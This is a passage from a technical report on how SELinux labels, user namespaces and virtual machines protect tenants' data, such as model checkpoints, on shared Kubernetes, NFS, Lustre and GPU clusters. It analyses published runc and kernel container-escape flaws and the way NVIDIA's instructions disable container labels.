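Extending the method to other volumes took nine more releases. The developers found working applications in which a privileged pod and an ordinary pod shared a volume, so version 1.32 added an opt-out setting, which they had hoped to avoid. Version 1.36 made that setting a permanent part of Kubernetes, and version 1.37, in August 2026, turned on context mounts for all suitable volumes.

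Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* lists the conditions. In version 1.37, they amount to these:

- The node has SELinux enabled.
- The pod gets the volume through a persistent volume claim, which is a request for storage that can outlast the pod.
- The specification sets an SELinux level for the pod or for every container in it.
- The storage driver declares `seLinuxMount: true`. Kubernetes' built-in drivers for iSCSI and Fibre Channel also qualify.
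- The pod does not opt out.

If a pod does not meet all of these conditions, the runtime relabels the files one by one as before, provided the volume can store labels.

Many pods fail the condition about the level because their specification does not set one. The runtime then chooses a random pair of categories, but only after the kubelet has mounted the volume, which is too late for the mount option. Pods on EKS Auto Mode that rely on automatic labels therefore do not benefit. OpenShift writes the namespace's level into each pod, so its pods benefit if their storage driver supports the method.

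### Pods that no longer start together

Some pods that used to run together on one node no longer can, because the volume has only one label:

| Two pods using one volume on the same node | Recursive relabelling | Context mount |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Both work | Both work |
| Different labels | Both start, but the first loses access | The second waits |
| Different labels and different subdirectories | Both work | The second waits |
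| One privileged and one ordinary | Both work | The second waits |

The change is arguably an improvement for two pods with different labels, because the running pod keeps access to its data and the owner of the new pod gets a message that explains the problem. Before the change, pods with different labels could use separate subdirectories of the same volume, because the runtime relabelled only the part that each pod used. The Kubernetes project has not seen anyone depend on this. Privileged pods could also share a volume with other pods, because the runtime does not relabel volumes for privileged pods and SELinux does not check their categories.

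The second pod stays in the state `ContainerCreating` until the first pod is gone and the node has unmounted the volume. If the first pod is a long training job, this may take weeks. An earlier design rejected the second pod instead of making it wait. In a test, Kubernetes kept replacing the rejected pod and sending the replacement to the same node, which produced hundreds of rejected pods in about a minute.

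A pod's author opts out by setting `seLinuxChangePolicy: Recursive` in the pod's security context. If a privileged pod and an ordinary pod share a volume, the ordinary one needs this setting. If two ordinary pods use different subdirectories of the same volume, both need it. Pods with the same label cannot share a volume on one node if only one has opted out, because the node would have to mount the volume both with and without the mount option.

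An administrator can apply the opt-out to a whole namespace or cluster with a policy tool such as Kyverno. Kubernetes' documents conflict on whether an administrator can turn off the feature itself in version 1.37. According to the release announcement, this is possible until version 1.38, but the design document describes the feature as already locked on in 1.37.

### What OpenShift's telemetry measured

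The Kubernetes project based its decision on data from OpenShift clusters, which run SELinux in enforcing mode. Since version 1.28, the kubelet has counted pods that start under the old method but would not start with context mounts. A separate controller, which is optional in Kubernetes, compares all pods in the cluster and warns about any two that would conflict if they ran on the same node.

| Date | Clusters where the kubelet counted a conflict | Clusters with warnings from the controller |
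|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Under 2% | No figure |
| January 2026 | About 0.9% | About 0.3% |
| May 2026 | About 1.2% | About 0.4% |

The kubelet figures for 2026 cover clusters running Kubernetes 1.32 or later, and the controller figures cover those running 1.33 or later. The Kubernetes project attributes the rise between January and May to older clusters, with older applications, that upgraded during that time. The May figure was within the limit for turning the feature on, which was 2% of clusters.

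These are shares of clusters, not pods. In 2024, more than half of the affected clusters had fewer than ten such pods, so a typical affected administrator had only a few to fix. The kubelet's count leaves out pods that would conflict but happened to run on different nodes. The controller checks for those, so its figure should be higher than the kubelet's, but it is lower. This may be because some clusters were not running the controller, or because the newer clusters in its sample had fewer old applications.

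OpenShift is useful for finding conflicts between privileged and ordinary pods, but less so for conflicts between ordinary pods with different labels, because all pods in an OpenShift namespace normally have the same level. A cluster where users choose a separate level for each pod could have more conflicts than these figures indicate.

### Two nodes, two labels, one volume

A context mount applies only to the node that makes it. The label is in that node's kernel, not on the storage, and other nodes do not receive it. If the storage allows several nodes to use a volume at once, each can mount it under a different label. The design document works through the possible combinations for pod A, with `c1,c2` on node Alpha, and pod B, which starts later with `c8,c9` on node Beta:

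| Method on Alpha | Method on Beta | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive relabelling | Recursive relabelling | B can use the files, and A loses access |
| Context mount | Context mount | Both can use the files |
| Recursive relabelling | Context mount | Both can use the files |

In the last case, the files have A's categories on the storage, so B should not be able to read them. But Beta's kernel ignores the stored labels and applies the dominance rule to the label from its own mount, and B satisfies that rule.

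A context label therefore records which pod the node mounted the volume for, and it protects the mounted directory on that node, not the data itself. If another container on Beta escapes and finds the directory, the kernel compares the container's categories with `c8,c9` and denies access. The label does not control who can mount the volume elsewhere, and it disappears when the node unmounts the volume.

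This also applies to a disk that only one node can use at a time. After A has stopped, Kubernetes can attach the disk to node Beta and mount it there for B, with B's categories. Recursive relabelling would also have given B access, but only by rewriting the labels on the files, and a pod still using the old categories would have lost access. With context mounts, two pods with unrelated categories can read and change the same files for months without an SELinux error on either node.

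Kubernetes warns about pods that use different labels for the same volume on two nodes only because the pods might later run on the same node, where one would have to wait. That makes sense for a feature meant to speed up mounting. Keeping different tenants' data separate depends on earlier decisions by Kubernetes about which volumes a pod may use, and by the storage system about which machines may connect. OpenShift's namespace levels keep the label the same on every node, but if an administrator gives two namespaces access to the same storage, each will mount it under its own level.

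### Labelled NFS

Large clusters often keep checkpoints on a shared file system that every node mounts over the network. Some of these systems can store a label with each file, so all nodes get the same label. In most systems that do this, the servers only store the label, and each node's kernel has to check it.

The Network File System (NFS) lets many client machines use directories on a server. For a long time, a Linux client gave every file on an NFS mount the same label, either the default `nfs_t` or one from a context mount. Fedora's *Enable SELinux Labeled NFS Support* (2013) announced support for labeling files individually, which became part of NFS version 4.2.

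Haynes (2014), in *Requirements for Labeled NFS*, described three ways for clients and servers to handle labels:

- In full mode, the client sends the label of the requesting process along with the request. The server checks it against the file's label, and the client then makes its own check.
- In limited server mode, the server stores labels and returns them to clients but cannot enforce them. Only the clients check.
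- In guest mode, only the client or only the server supports labels, and it has to assign labels to the other side's files or requests by some other rule, such as the network address.

Haynes warns that in limited server mode, a single client that does not make the label checks breaks the security model. If a server stores tenant A's checkpoint with the label `s0:c1,c2`, a node with SELinux in enforcing mode will not let tenant B's container open it. But a node with SELinux switched off, or one whose kernel an attacker has taken over, can request the same file, and the server will send it if the ordinary permissions allow.

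Full mode is stronger but still relies on the client to report the process's label correctly. The server can limit which labels it accepts from a given part of the network. In Haynes's example, it refuses a request labelled Top Secret from a network that is cleared only for Secret. This would help on a cluster where each node belongs to one tenant, because the server could reject any other tenant's categories from that node. If tenants share nodes, the server has to accept all of their categories from each node, and a compromised node could use any of them in its requests.

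The Linux NFS server has an export option called `security_label`. According to the manual page in CentOS's source repository, the option lets clients set and retrieve labels but works only if all clients have a consistent security policy. This behavior matches limited server mode.

The option is off by default. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.3 had made individual labels available to clients, which could cause unexpected permission errors after a server upgrade, according to a Red Hat Bugzilla entry. Red Hat later turned them off unless an administrator asks for them. Another reason, according to the kernel change that did this in Collabora's copy of the source, is that one client's labels may make no sense to a client with a different policy. Without the option, clients use a single label for the whole mount and ignore the categories on the server's files.

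### Lustre

Lustre is a parallel file system, common on supercomputers, that spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read them at high speed. Its clients store labels in the usual `security.selinux` attribute, and each client's kernel enforces them. The servers do not need SELinux.

*SELinux MLS on Lustre for enhanced isolation* (Buisson, 2016), a talk for the storage company DDN, described a plan for containers that is close to what a shared AI cluster needs. A customer wanted to run cancer genome analyses for its own research groups and for outside companies. All containers could read a common input directory at the level `s0`. Each team's output directory had its own category at a higher sensitivity, `s1`, and Docker started the team's containers at the same level.

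The plan used the multilevel security policy, which stops processes from writing to files at a lower security level, so the teams could not change the shared input. With ordinary container labels, any team could have changed the input unless its SELinux type or file permissions prevented it.

Buisson stressed that the data is unprotected unless every node that can reach it enforces the policy, and proposed that the servers check this. The Lustre feature that resulted works as follows:

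1. A helper program on the client puts together a status string, such as `1:mls:31:40afb76d...`. The 1 means that SELinux is enforcing its policy, and the rest gives the policy's name, version and checksum.
2. The client sends the string to the server with its requests. The administrator can choose to refresh it for every request or every few seconds.
3. The server compares it with the string that the administrator has set for that group of clients, which Lustre calls a nodemap.
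4. If the strings differ, the client gets "Permission denied".

Buisson (2019) writes in *Lustre Security* that Lustre has included the check since versions 2.13 and 2.12.1, and calls it a safeguard for security administrators. It catches a node that somebody has reinstalled without SELinux or left in permissive mode. It is weaker against an attacker with full control of a node, because the client itself produces the string being checked. Such an attacker could switch off enforcement and keep sending the expected string.

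Lustre's other protections do not depend on SELinux. Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* recommends that multi-tenant sites use nodemaps, which limit each group of clients to its own part of the file system, and Kerberos or shared keys, which stop one tenant's machines from posing as another's. The servers enforce both. Clients can also encrypt files, which hides their contents even from storage administrators. In Buisson's 2016 design, each container mounted Lustre separately with its own credentials, so the servers could limit two containers on one node to different directories, and SELinux only had to separate members of the same group.

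At least one version of Lustre checks labels on the server. In Cray's *lustre-sda*, the metadata servers, which handle file names and permissions, carry out SELinux checks. Cray used it in a storage product called the ClusterStor Secure Data Appliance.

### CephFS, BeeGFS and VAST

CephFS, the file system of the open-source storage system Ceph, can also store a label for each file. *ceph*, a kernel patch by Yan from May 2019, has the client work out a new file's label and send it to Ceph's metadata server in the same request that creates the file, so the file never exists without its label. As in limited server mode, the client's kernel checks the label when a process opens the file.

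Support for stored SELinux labels on CephFS is a build option in the Linux kernel, so some nodes may lack it. Red Hat added it to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 in 2020. According to Red Hat Bugzilla, files that had no label before the change keep the default `cephfs_t:s0` until somebody relabels them. An old checkpoint directory would therefore have no categories, even if the pods that use it do.

BeeGFS, another parallel file system, also leaves enforcement to the clients. According to its documentation, administrators should configure SELinux consistently on every machine that mounts the file system, but should avoid running it on the servers for performance reasons. Clients may cache labels, so by default a new label on a directory can take up to a second to reach all of them. Until then, a client may still allow access under the old label. Administrators can turn the cache off, but this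 reduces performance.

VAST Data, which sells storage systems for AI clusters, describes its support for labels as limited server mode in *NFSv4.2 Security Labels*. In this mode, the system stores and returns labels but does not use them to decide who gets access. An administrator has to enable NFS 4.2 separately for each tenant, and nodes have to mount the storage with that version.

VAST reports the label `unconfined_u:object_r:usr_t:s0` for any file that has none. The type `usr_t` is normally for files in `/usr`, which the standard container policy lets containers read, and the level `s0` has no categories. If a machine without label support writes a checkpoint to VAST, SELinux on the other nodes would probably let any container read it but not change it. A default type that containers cannot use would be safer. An administrator can prevent such access by labelling the files or by using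 a context mount, which replaces the default on that node.

Stored labels on shared storage can also reintroduce the problem of recursive relabelling. A VAST volume mounted with NFS 4.2 has `seclabel` among its mount options, which the kubelet checks for. Unless the storage driver supports context mounts, the runtime would try to relabel the volume over the network for each new pod. If two pods had different random categories, relabelling the volume for one could block the other's access to the files, even if they ran on different nodes. Without NFS 4.2, the kubelet would not find `seclabel` and the runtime would not relabel the files, but they would all have the same label.

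### Copies in an object store

Clusters often archive checkpoints in an object store such as Amazon S3. Programs send and fetch whole objects over the network, and each object consists of data, a name and some metadata that the store defines. An object store is not a Linux file system, and SELinux plays no part in how it decides who gets access.

When a program opens a checkpoint to upload it, the kernel checks the file's label. The program then reads the contents and sends them to the store. An ordinary upload does not copy the label, because the label is in an extended attribute rather than in the contents. The store's own accounts, keys and access rules then determine who can read the uploaded copy.

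A download creates a new file, which gets its label on the machine where it arrives. Suppose a pod with the categories `c1,c2` uploads a checkpoint that its owner trained to object storage, and a pod with `c8,c9` has a key to download it. The second pod's copy will normally have `c8,c9`, either from the process that creates it or from the volume's context label. SELinux will then deny the first pod access to the copy.

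A backup program could save the original label in the object's metadata and restore it after the download. GNU tar has an option to record SELinux labels in an archive. Saved labels help an administrator restore a file system as it was, but they do not restrict access to the stored copy. Anyone who can download the archive can read the checkpoint on a machine without SELinux, or extract it without restoring the label.

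## What the labels did in the runc container escapes

The kernel's label checks matter most when a process gets out of its container and can reach other files on the host. Several well-documented escapes used bugs in runc, the program that starts most containers for Docker, containerd and CRI-O. runc normally runs as root on the host, where it prepares the container's file tree, sets the container's SELinux label and then starts the container's program. SELinux could stop some of these escapes but not others, depending mainly on whether the kernel was checking the container's label or runc's.

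### CVE-2019-5736: overwriting runc

In February 2019, Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer, announced a flaw that let a process running as root in a container overwrite the host's copy of runc. The next time the host used runc, it would run the attacker's code as root. Every version at the time was vulnerable.

Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2019-5736*, wrote that the default AppArmor profile did not block the attack, and neither did Fedora's default SELinux policy, because containers seemed to run with the runtime's own type, `container_runtime_t`. According to a footnote, the SELinux policy failed only with `moby-engine`, one of Fedora's two Docker packages. The `docker` package and Podman ran containers as `container_t`, which blocked the attack.

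In a post for Red Hat, Walsh objected to the main statement and explained the test result. The `moby-engine` package started Docker without `--selinux-enabled`, so the containers had no labels of their own even though SELinux was enforcing policy on the host. Docker's own package, `docker-ce`, was vulnerable for the same reason. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-5736*, SELinux in enforcing mode mitigated the flaw on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.

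Walsh's post includes the kernel's record of a blocked attempt, with the labels of the attacking process and of the runc program:

`system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c43,c93`

`system_u:object_r:container_runtime_exec_t:s0`

Type enforcement blocked this write because `container_t` may not write to files of type `container_runtime_exec_t`. The category rule alone would have allowed the write, because the runc file is at plain `s0`, which every process dominates.

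The log is good evidence that types can protect the host's programs, but it is not evidence about the separation between tenants. That separation still depended on the write failing, because if the write had succeeded, the attacker's code would have run with runc's rights, and the category rule does not constrain runc.

### CVE-2024-21626: a way into the host's file system

LWN explains that runc, from version 1.0.0-rc93, accidentally left a reference to a host directory open while it started a container. A container's process could use that reference to start outside its own file tree and reach the host's whole file system. Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the flaw, and runc 1.1.12 fixed it in January 2024.

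OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) describes two main forms of the attack. In one, someone starts a container from a malicious image. In the other, a hostile process inside a container waits for an administrator to run a command there. Both have variants that overwrite programs on the host.

According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-001 Leaky Vessels* (2024), SELinux "prevents the container processes from accessing host content and mitigates this attack". Red Hat's *CVE-2024-21626* lowers the flaw's impact on OpenShift to Moderate because SELinux provides this protection and Red Hat does not support disabling it there. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, was more cautious, recommending SELinux and user namespaces to reduce the impact of a breakout but warning that they "do not stop it from happening entirely".

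The two statements are compatible. SELinux does not fix the bug in runc, so the process can still end up outside its file tree. But the process keeps its SELinux label, and the kernel should block it from changing the host's programs or reading most system files.

Red Hat's wording is still too broad, because an escaped process could read a password that another tenant had built into an image or change files in a volume shared with `:z`.

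With this flaw, protection depends on categories as well as types. If the escaped process has the level `s0:c43,c93` and reaches another tenant's volume at `s0:c309,c383`, only the categories protect the volume, and the kernel should deny access. Walsh published a log of a denial under the type rule in 2019, but neither Red Hat nor Sarai published one for a denial based on categories.

### The three flaws of November 2025

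Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three related flaws in runc on 5 November 2025. They involve `/proc`, a directory of virtual files that the kernel uses to report on processes and accept changes to its settings. Some of these files affect the whole machine, and runc is supposed to stop containers from writing to them, because a container that can do so may be able to crash the host or take it over.

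To exploit the flaws, an attacker has to start containers with custom mounts. A Dockerfile, the set of instructions for building an image, can request such mounts, so a service that builds images from strangers' Dockerfiles is also exposed.

runc hides dangerous files by mounting the harmless device `/dev/null` over them. In CVE-2025-31133, an attacker could replace the device while runc was working, and runc would then make a dangerous file writable instead. SELinux would not have blocked the write, because runc gives this mount the container's own label, whose type and categories the container may use. Docker and Podman's default AppArmor profile, which forbids writing to the paths of such files, would have blocked it.

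**CVE-2025-52565** allowed a similar replacement when runc set up `/dev/console`, the container's terminal. runc does not relabel that mount, so the dangerous file would have kept its original label, and SELinux's default policy should have stopped the container from writing to it. The default AppArmor profile would have stopped the attack that SELinux missed, but not this one, because containers are allowed to use `/dev/console`.

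runc sets a container's label by writing it to a file in `/proc`. **CVE-2025-52881** let an attacker redirect this write to another file there. In the simplest version of the attack, the write has no effect, so the container's program runs with runc's label. An attacker could combine this with CVE-2025-52565 to remove the protection SELinux would otherwise have given.

According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), the resulting type is probably `container_runtime_t`. The runc developers had not tested the effect in depth but thought SELinux might still provide some protection. That seems unlikely on systems with a policy like openSUSE's, which leaves this type unconfined.

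In the full version of the attack, runc's write goes to one of the dangerous files, so runc itself damages the host. According to Sarai, neither SELinux nor AppArmor can prevent this, because the runtime normally has permission to write to such files. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* repeats that assessment and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

Administrators therefore had to rely on the patch. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881 runc* (2025) records the first fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 on 7 November, two days after the announcement, and the first for OpenShift 4.17 on 22 January 2026, eleven weeks after it.

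### Why SELinux has to trust the runtime

In the 2019 and 2024 attacks, the attacker's own process requested access to the host's files, so the rules for `container_t` applied. In CVE-2025-31133, runc gave the attacker a file whose label already allowed access. In the full version of CVE-2025-52881, runc itself wrote to the dangerous file, so the container's label was irrelevant.

Security engineers call a program like runc a confused deputy, because an attacker can trick it into misusing powers it legitimately needs. SELinux cannot take these powers away, because runc needs them to mount file systems, change kernel settings and label processes for any tenant. The kernel has no information about which tenant runc is working for, or whether runc's developers intended the write it has requested.

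A less serious flaw from July 2026 has a severity score of 3.3. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), a malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create certain links in a host directory. Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* adds that Docker's way of preparing images prevents the attack, while Podman and containerd lack that protection. Again, runc makes the changes to the host, so confining the container does not prevent them.

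Attackers had found ways around the labelling step before 2025. One flaw, CVE-2019-16884, let them divert the label into an ordinary file, and Walsh confirmed in Red Hat Bugzilla that it affected SELinux as well as AppArmor. The fix mainly checked that runc was writing to a real file in `/proc`, but not that it was the right one. runc's security advisories include another bypass of both modules, from March 2023. Sarai and the other developers knew that the 2019 fix was incomplete and were working on a better one when researchers reported CVE-2025-52881. They then checked every write in runc and found no others that an attacker could misuse this way.

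Switching to another runtime would not have been a reliable fix. Sarai reported that two alternatives, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to GPUs adds another privileged program to container startup, and it has also had flaws that allowed container escapes.

An administrator can at least check whether a container has received its label. In Red Hat's *Bug 1663068*, from January 2019, a container's process had this label while the host reported that SELinux was enforcing its policy:

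`unconfined_u:system_r:container_runtime_t:s0-s0:c0.c1023`

The cause was probably different from CVE-2025-52881, but a container would keep this kind of label if runc failed to set a new one. The label's type is exempt from the category rule, and its high level includes every category anyway. Walsh warned in the same discussion that the usual command, `id -Z`, might report the wrong label inside a container, and asked the tester to read the label from `/proc`.

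### Protecting the host and protecting other tenants

The five flaws tested types and categories to different degrees:

| Flaw | Protection of the host by type | Protection of other tenants by category |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Held if the runtime labelled the container | Not tested |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Should block changes to the host and most reading | Should protect files with another tenant's categories |
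| CVE-2025-31133 | Failed, because runc relabelled the dangerous file | Not tested directly, but lost if the attacker took over the host |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Should have held if runc applied the label | Not tested |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Failed | Failed, because the container could keep runc's exempt type |

In these attacks, the attackers either tried to take over the host, which would have given them everyone's files, or avoided the label. None of the attacks required a container to guess another's categories or exploited an error in the dominance rule, so using more categories for each tenant would not have helped against the three flaws of 2025.

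The table also provides little direct evidence that categories keep tenants apart. Only CVE-2024-21626 gave an attacker a path to other tenants' files without changing the attacker's label, and the prediction for that case is based on the policy rather than a published test.

### Flaws in the kernel

SELinux is part of the kernel and stores its labels, policy and enforcement setting in kernel memory. An attacker who can change that memory can give a process another label or switch the checks off. SELinux can make some kernel bugs harder to reach, but it cannot reliably contain an attacker who has already exploited one.

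Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw from July 2026, CVE-2026-53362, through which a user inside a container could escape to the host, "bypassing SELinux enforcement", and become root. When the kernel split up large IPv6 packets, it miscalculated a length and wrote past the end of a buffer. An attacker could use this to read and write any kernel memory. The flaw affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. OpenShift was not affected because its nodes run version 9.

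Such an attacker can bypass both types and categories. If two tenants share a kernel with this flaw, either could reach the other's checkpoints, no matter how carefully the administrator has assigned the labels.

An attacker can exploit Copy Fail, the kernel bug that made GNOME's plans for virtual machines more urgent, without changing SELinux's data. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) mentions SELinux only among general measures that limit local access, such as disabling SSH. A working exploit was public on 29 April 2026, five days before Red Hat released its first fix.

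Sean Rickerd of Red Hat (2026) tried the exploit on an OpenShift node and became root inside the container within seconds. He then tried several ways to reach the host, but all failed. His process was still in a user namespace and had almost none of root's usual capabilities. Rickerd credits OpenShift's security context constraints, SELinux and the lack of capabilities. He did not test them separately, so the result does not show how much SELinux contributed.

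The test also covered only escape to the host, not the damage that Copy Fail can do to other tenants through shared image layers, which Xint describes for Kubernetes.

### What user namespaces add

A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs. Root inside the container can then be an ordinary user on the host, and the host's file permissions apply to it. This protection does not depend on SELinux labels, so it can still work when a label is wrong.

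A user namespace that maps the container's root to an unprivileged host user would have blocked three of the five runc flaws. An attacker exploiting the 2019 flaw could not have overwritten the runc binary, because that file belongs to the host's real root. For CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565, file permissions would have stopped the container from writing to the dangerous files in `/proc`. The user namespace would also have reduced the damage from CVE-2024-21626.

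Rootless containers prevent an attacker from using CVE-2025-52881 to take over the host. runc itself runs as an ordinary user, so it lacks permission to write to the dangerous files even if an attacker tricks it into trying. Giving the container a user namespace is not enough, because runc may still be running as root on the host.

Running the container's program as a non-root user, which is OpenShift's default, also helps against the 2019 flaw and the first two of the 2025 flaws. But an attacker with a kernel exploit such as Copy Fail may be able to first become root inside the container. A user namespace still limits what that root user can do on the host.

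User namespaces can also separate tenants if the runtime assigns each tenant a different range of host user IDs. An escaped process then lacks the owner's permissions on other tenants' files. This does not work if all the containers run under one host account, as on GNOME's runners.

In 2019, Walsh wrote in the post for Red Hat that almost nobody used user namespaces, because Linux file systems did not support them well. OpenShift's `restricted-v3` rules now require them. However, user namespaces also let ordinary users reach kernel code that would otherwise be available only to root. An attacker needs this access to exploit CVE-2026-53362, and the default settings of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 provide it.

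Red Hat's workaround was to turn off user namespaces, which also disables rootless Podman. Its *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) offers the same workaround for Dirty Frag, another group of kernel flaws from 2026. An administrator who follows this advice loses the best protection against CVE-2025-52881. For sites that depend on rootless containers, Red Hat recommends installing the new kernel instead.

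### What virtual machines add

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel controls only the guest. To reach other tenants, the attacker also needs a flaw in the software that runs the machine, as with VENOM, or in the parts of the host's kernel that handle requests from guests. A container can usually call much more of the host's kernel directly.

This has become more important as AI systems find kernel bugs faster. Cybernews' *AI finds Linux kernel bug that can grant root access* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, and reports advice to run untrusted programs in microVMs. An attacker needs only one bug that helps them escape from a container, although many of those counted would not.

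Researchers also found ways out of virtual machines in 2026. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw in KVM that Hyunwoo Kim demonstrated. The vulnerable code had been in the kernel since 2010. Most machines no longer use it, but it runs when a host lets guests start their own virtual machines. A provider can reduce the risk by offering that feature only to tenants who need it.

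PwnEscape, which became public in October, was in the host's networking code. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, Paulos Yibelo used it to get from a Firecracker microVM to root on the host. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without its jailer, a tool that limits what the Firecracker process can do. Amazon said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

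An SELinux label on the Firecracker process would not have reliably stopped PwnEscape either. The exploit could read and write the host's memory before it took over the process, and an attacker with that access can also change the label. Operators who run their own KVM hosts have to install a patched host kernel and reboot.

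## NVIDIA GPU containers that run without labels

SELinux can contain an escaped process only if the container has its own label, and containers that use NVIDIA GPUs often run without one. On an AI cluster, these containers load the model checkpoints. Administrators usually turn the labels off because type enforcement denies the containers access to a few device files, but doing so also removes the protection that categories provide.

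### What a GPU container needs from the host

A program sends work to an NVIDIA GPU through device files, which look like ordinary files but connect to a driver in the kernel. `/dev/nvidia0` is the first GPU, and `/dev/nvidiactl` is a control device that programs use regardless of which GPU they have. The program also needs NVIDIA's driver libraries, and their version must match the host's driver.

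The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies both using a start-up hook, a program that the container runtime runs on the host while it prepares the container. David Gray of Red Hat explains that the hook mounts the host's driver libraries into the container. Otherwise, every image that might use a GPU would need its own copy.

Newer versions of the toolkit use the Container Device Interface (CDI), an open format for describing a device to any container runtime. CDI has been the default since version 1.18.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The toolkit writes a file that the runtime reads, as NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* explains. An older NVIDIA example lists `/dev/nvidia0` and two graphics devices, `/dev/dri/card1` and `/dev/dri/renderD128`. The toolkit still needs hooks for tasks such as updating the container's list of libraries.

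SELinux normally doesn't block the hook, which runs with the runtime's permissions. The libraries usually work too, because containers are allowed to read the host's files in `/usr`. They can fail if the driver's installer mislabeled them, so Gray's instructions include a `restorecon` command that resets the labels.

The device files are the main obstacle. In a Fedora forum thread, *How to use Nvidia container-toolkit without disabling selinux?*, a user wanted to run language models with Podman. NVIDIA's status program, `nvidia-smi`, could not read `/dev/nvidiactl`. The kernel's log gave these labels for the process and the device:

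`system_u:system_r:container_t:s0:c227,c662`

`system_u:object_r:xserver_misc_device_t:s0`

The GPU device has no categories, so the container's level dominates the device's level and the category rule allows the access. Type enforcement denies it, because the default policy does not let `container_t` use devices of type `xserver_misc_device_t`.

The device in the log has the host's label because the container used the host's device file. A runtime that runs as root can instead create a new device file inside the container, and that file gets the container's label. This may be why some GPU containers work when root starts them but fail for an ordinary user.

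The policy gives containers more access to the graphics devices in `/dev/dri`, which AMD and Intel GPUs use. Pods on OpenShift could not use these devices by default either until Red Hat changed the policy. In the policy source that openSUSE packaged in April 2024, the switch for these devices is on by default.

### The command in NVIDIA's instructions

In November 2026, NVIDIA's page on CDI still told Podman users to turn the labels off. Slightly shortened, its command is:

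`podman run --device nvidia.com/gpu=all --security-opt=label=disable ubuntu nvidia-smi`

An early version of NVIDIA's instructions had the same command without `label=disable`. NVIDIA added the option later and doesn't explain it on the current page, but the option prevents the denial in the Fedora log.

The option also exempts the container from the category rule, even though categories did not cause the problem. This can expose the container's checkpoints too, because a container without a label normally creates files without categories. If a training job with `label=disable` saves a checkpoint in a directory of type `container_file_t`, the checkpoint will normally get the label `container_file_t:s0`, and SELinux will let every labelled container read and change it. The directory's own categories may still keep other containers out, and a context mount would give the checkpoint the label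 the administrator chose.

NVIDIA's Docker command does not include `label=disable`. It works on most Docker hosts because Docker leaves SELinux labels off by default. If the administrator has turned them on, SELinux could deny a Docker container the same access.

In a similar setup on Kubernetes, leaving container labels off did not prevent SELinux errors. *Installing the GPU operator on SELinux enforced-nodes* describes a user who enforced SELinux policy on the nodes but turned off SELinux support in containerd, the container runtime. The user was installing the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for preparing Kubernetes nodes, which can install the driver from a container. The installation failed because the driver file had the type `var_lib_t` instead of the type SELinux requires for kernel modules.

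### Allowing the device and keeping the categories

An administrator can allow access to the device files without removing a container's label. The simplest way is an SELinux boolean, a switch in the policy that turns a group of rules on or off:

`setsebool -P container_use_xserver_devices 1`

openSUSE's manual page describes this switch, which is off by default, as mostly for GPU acceleration. The switch is fairly new, since it appears in the manual page from March 2025 but not in openSUSE's policy source from April 2024. Once it is on, NVIDIA's command should work without `label=disable`, and Podman will give the container its usual pair of categories.

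An older switch, `container_use_devices`, covers every kind of device. Both are off by default in *Module*, a reference page for the policy.

| Remedy | Which containers it affects | Categories still apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `label=disable` | The one started with it | No | Any file its Linux user may access |
| `container_use_xserver_devices` | All on the host | Yes | NVIDIA's devices and others of the same type |
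| `container_use_devices` | All on the host | Yes | Any device mounted into the container |
| `label=type:nvidia_container_t` | Those started with it | Yes, if the type is constrained | Whatever NVIDIA's policy allows |
| Relabelling the devices as `container_file_t` | All on the host | Yes | The relabelled devices |

In 2023, `container_use_devices` was not enough for NVIDIA GPUs. Dupont (2023), in *The container_use_devices boolean doesn't allow the map operation on NVIDIA GPU*, reported that `nvidia-smi` crashed in a Podman container even with the switch on. The switch let containers read and write the device but not map it, which means making part of it appear in the program's own memory. Dupont's workaround was a small policy module with one rule:

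`allow container_t xserver_misc_device_t:chr_file map;`

A log from Red Hat shows the same denial for `/dev/dri/renderD128`.

Both bugs are now fixed. Walsh replied to Dupont within minutes that version 2.218.0 of the container policy had the missing permission. Red Hat's *container-selinux bug fix and enhancement update* (2023) brought it to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 on 7 November 2023. Red Hat's tester had asked Dupont to verify the fix because the testing team might not have a suitable GPU. Dupont also wanted the fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.2, which some customers keep for longer, but the update's product list does not include that version, so those customers may still need Dupont's module.

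The `container_use_devices` switch is also too broad. *Security regression with respect to SELinux*, a Red Hat bug report by Greg Kurz, concerns OpenShift sandboxed containers, Red Hat's version of Kata Containers. Installing version 1.11.1 turns the switch on so that QEMU can use `/dev/sev`, a device for encrypting a virtual machine's memory, but this also relaxes the policy for ordinary containers on the same node. The bug is listed as unresolved, and Kurz wants a rule that gives only QEMU access to `/dev/sev`.

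Even with the switch on, a container needs a path to the device file and permission to open it. Runtimes normally also give the kernel a list of the devices each container may use. Rootless containers usually lack that list, but file permissions keep an ordinary user away from the host's disks. Kurz's statement that the switch gives all containers access to all host devices is therefore too strong.

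The switch still removes a useful protection. A disk's device file gives access to the raw data of every file on the disk, so a process that reads it bypasses the labels on those files. If an administrator mistakenly gives a container a disk device, SELinux can block access to it only when the switch is off. For NVIDIA GPUs, `container_use_xserver_devices` is safer because it does not cover disks.

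### NVIDIA's own SELinux policy

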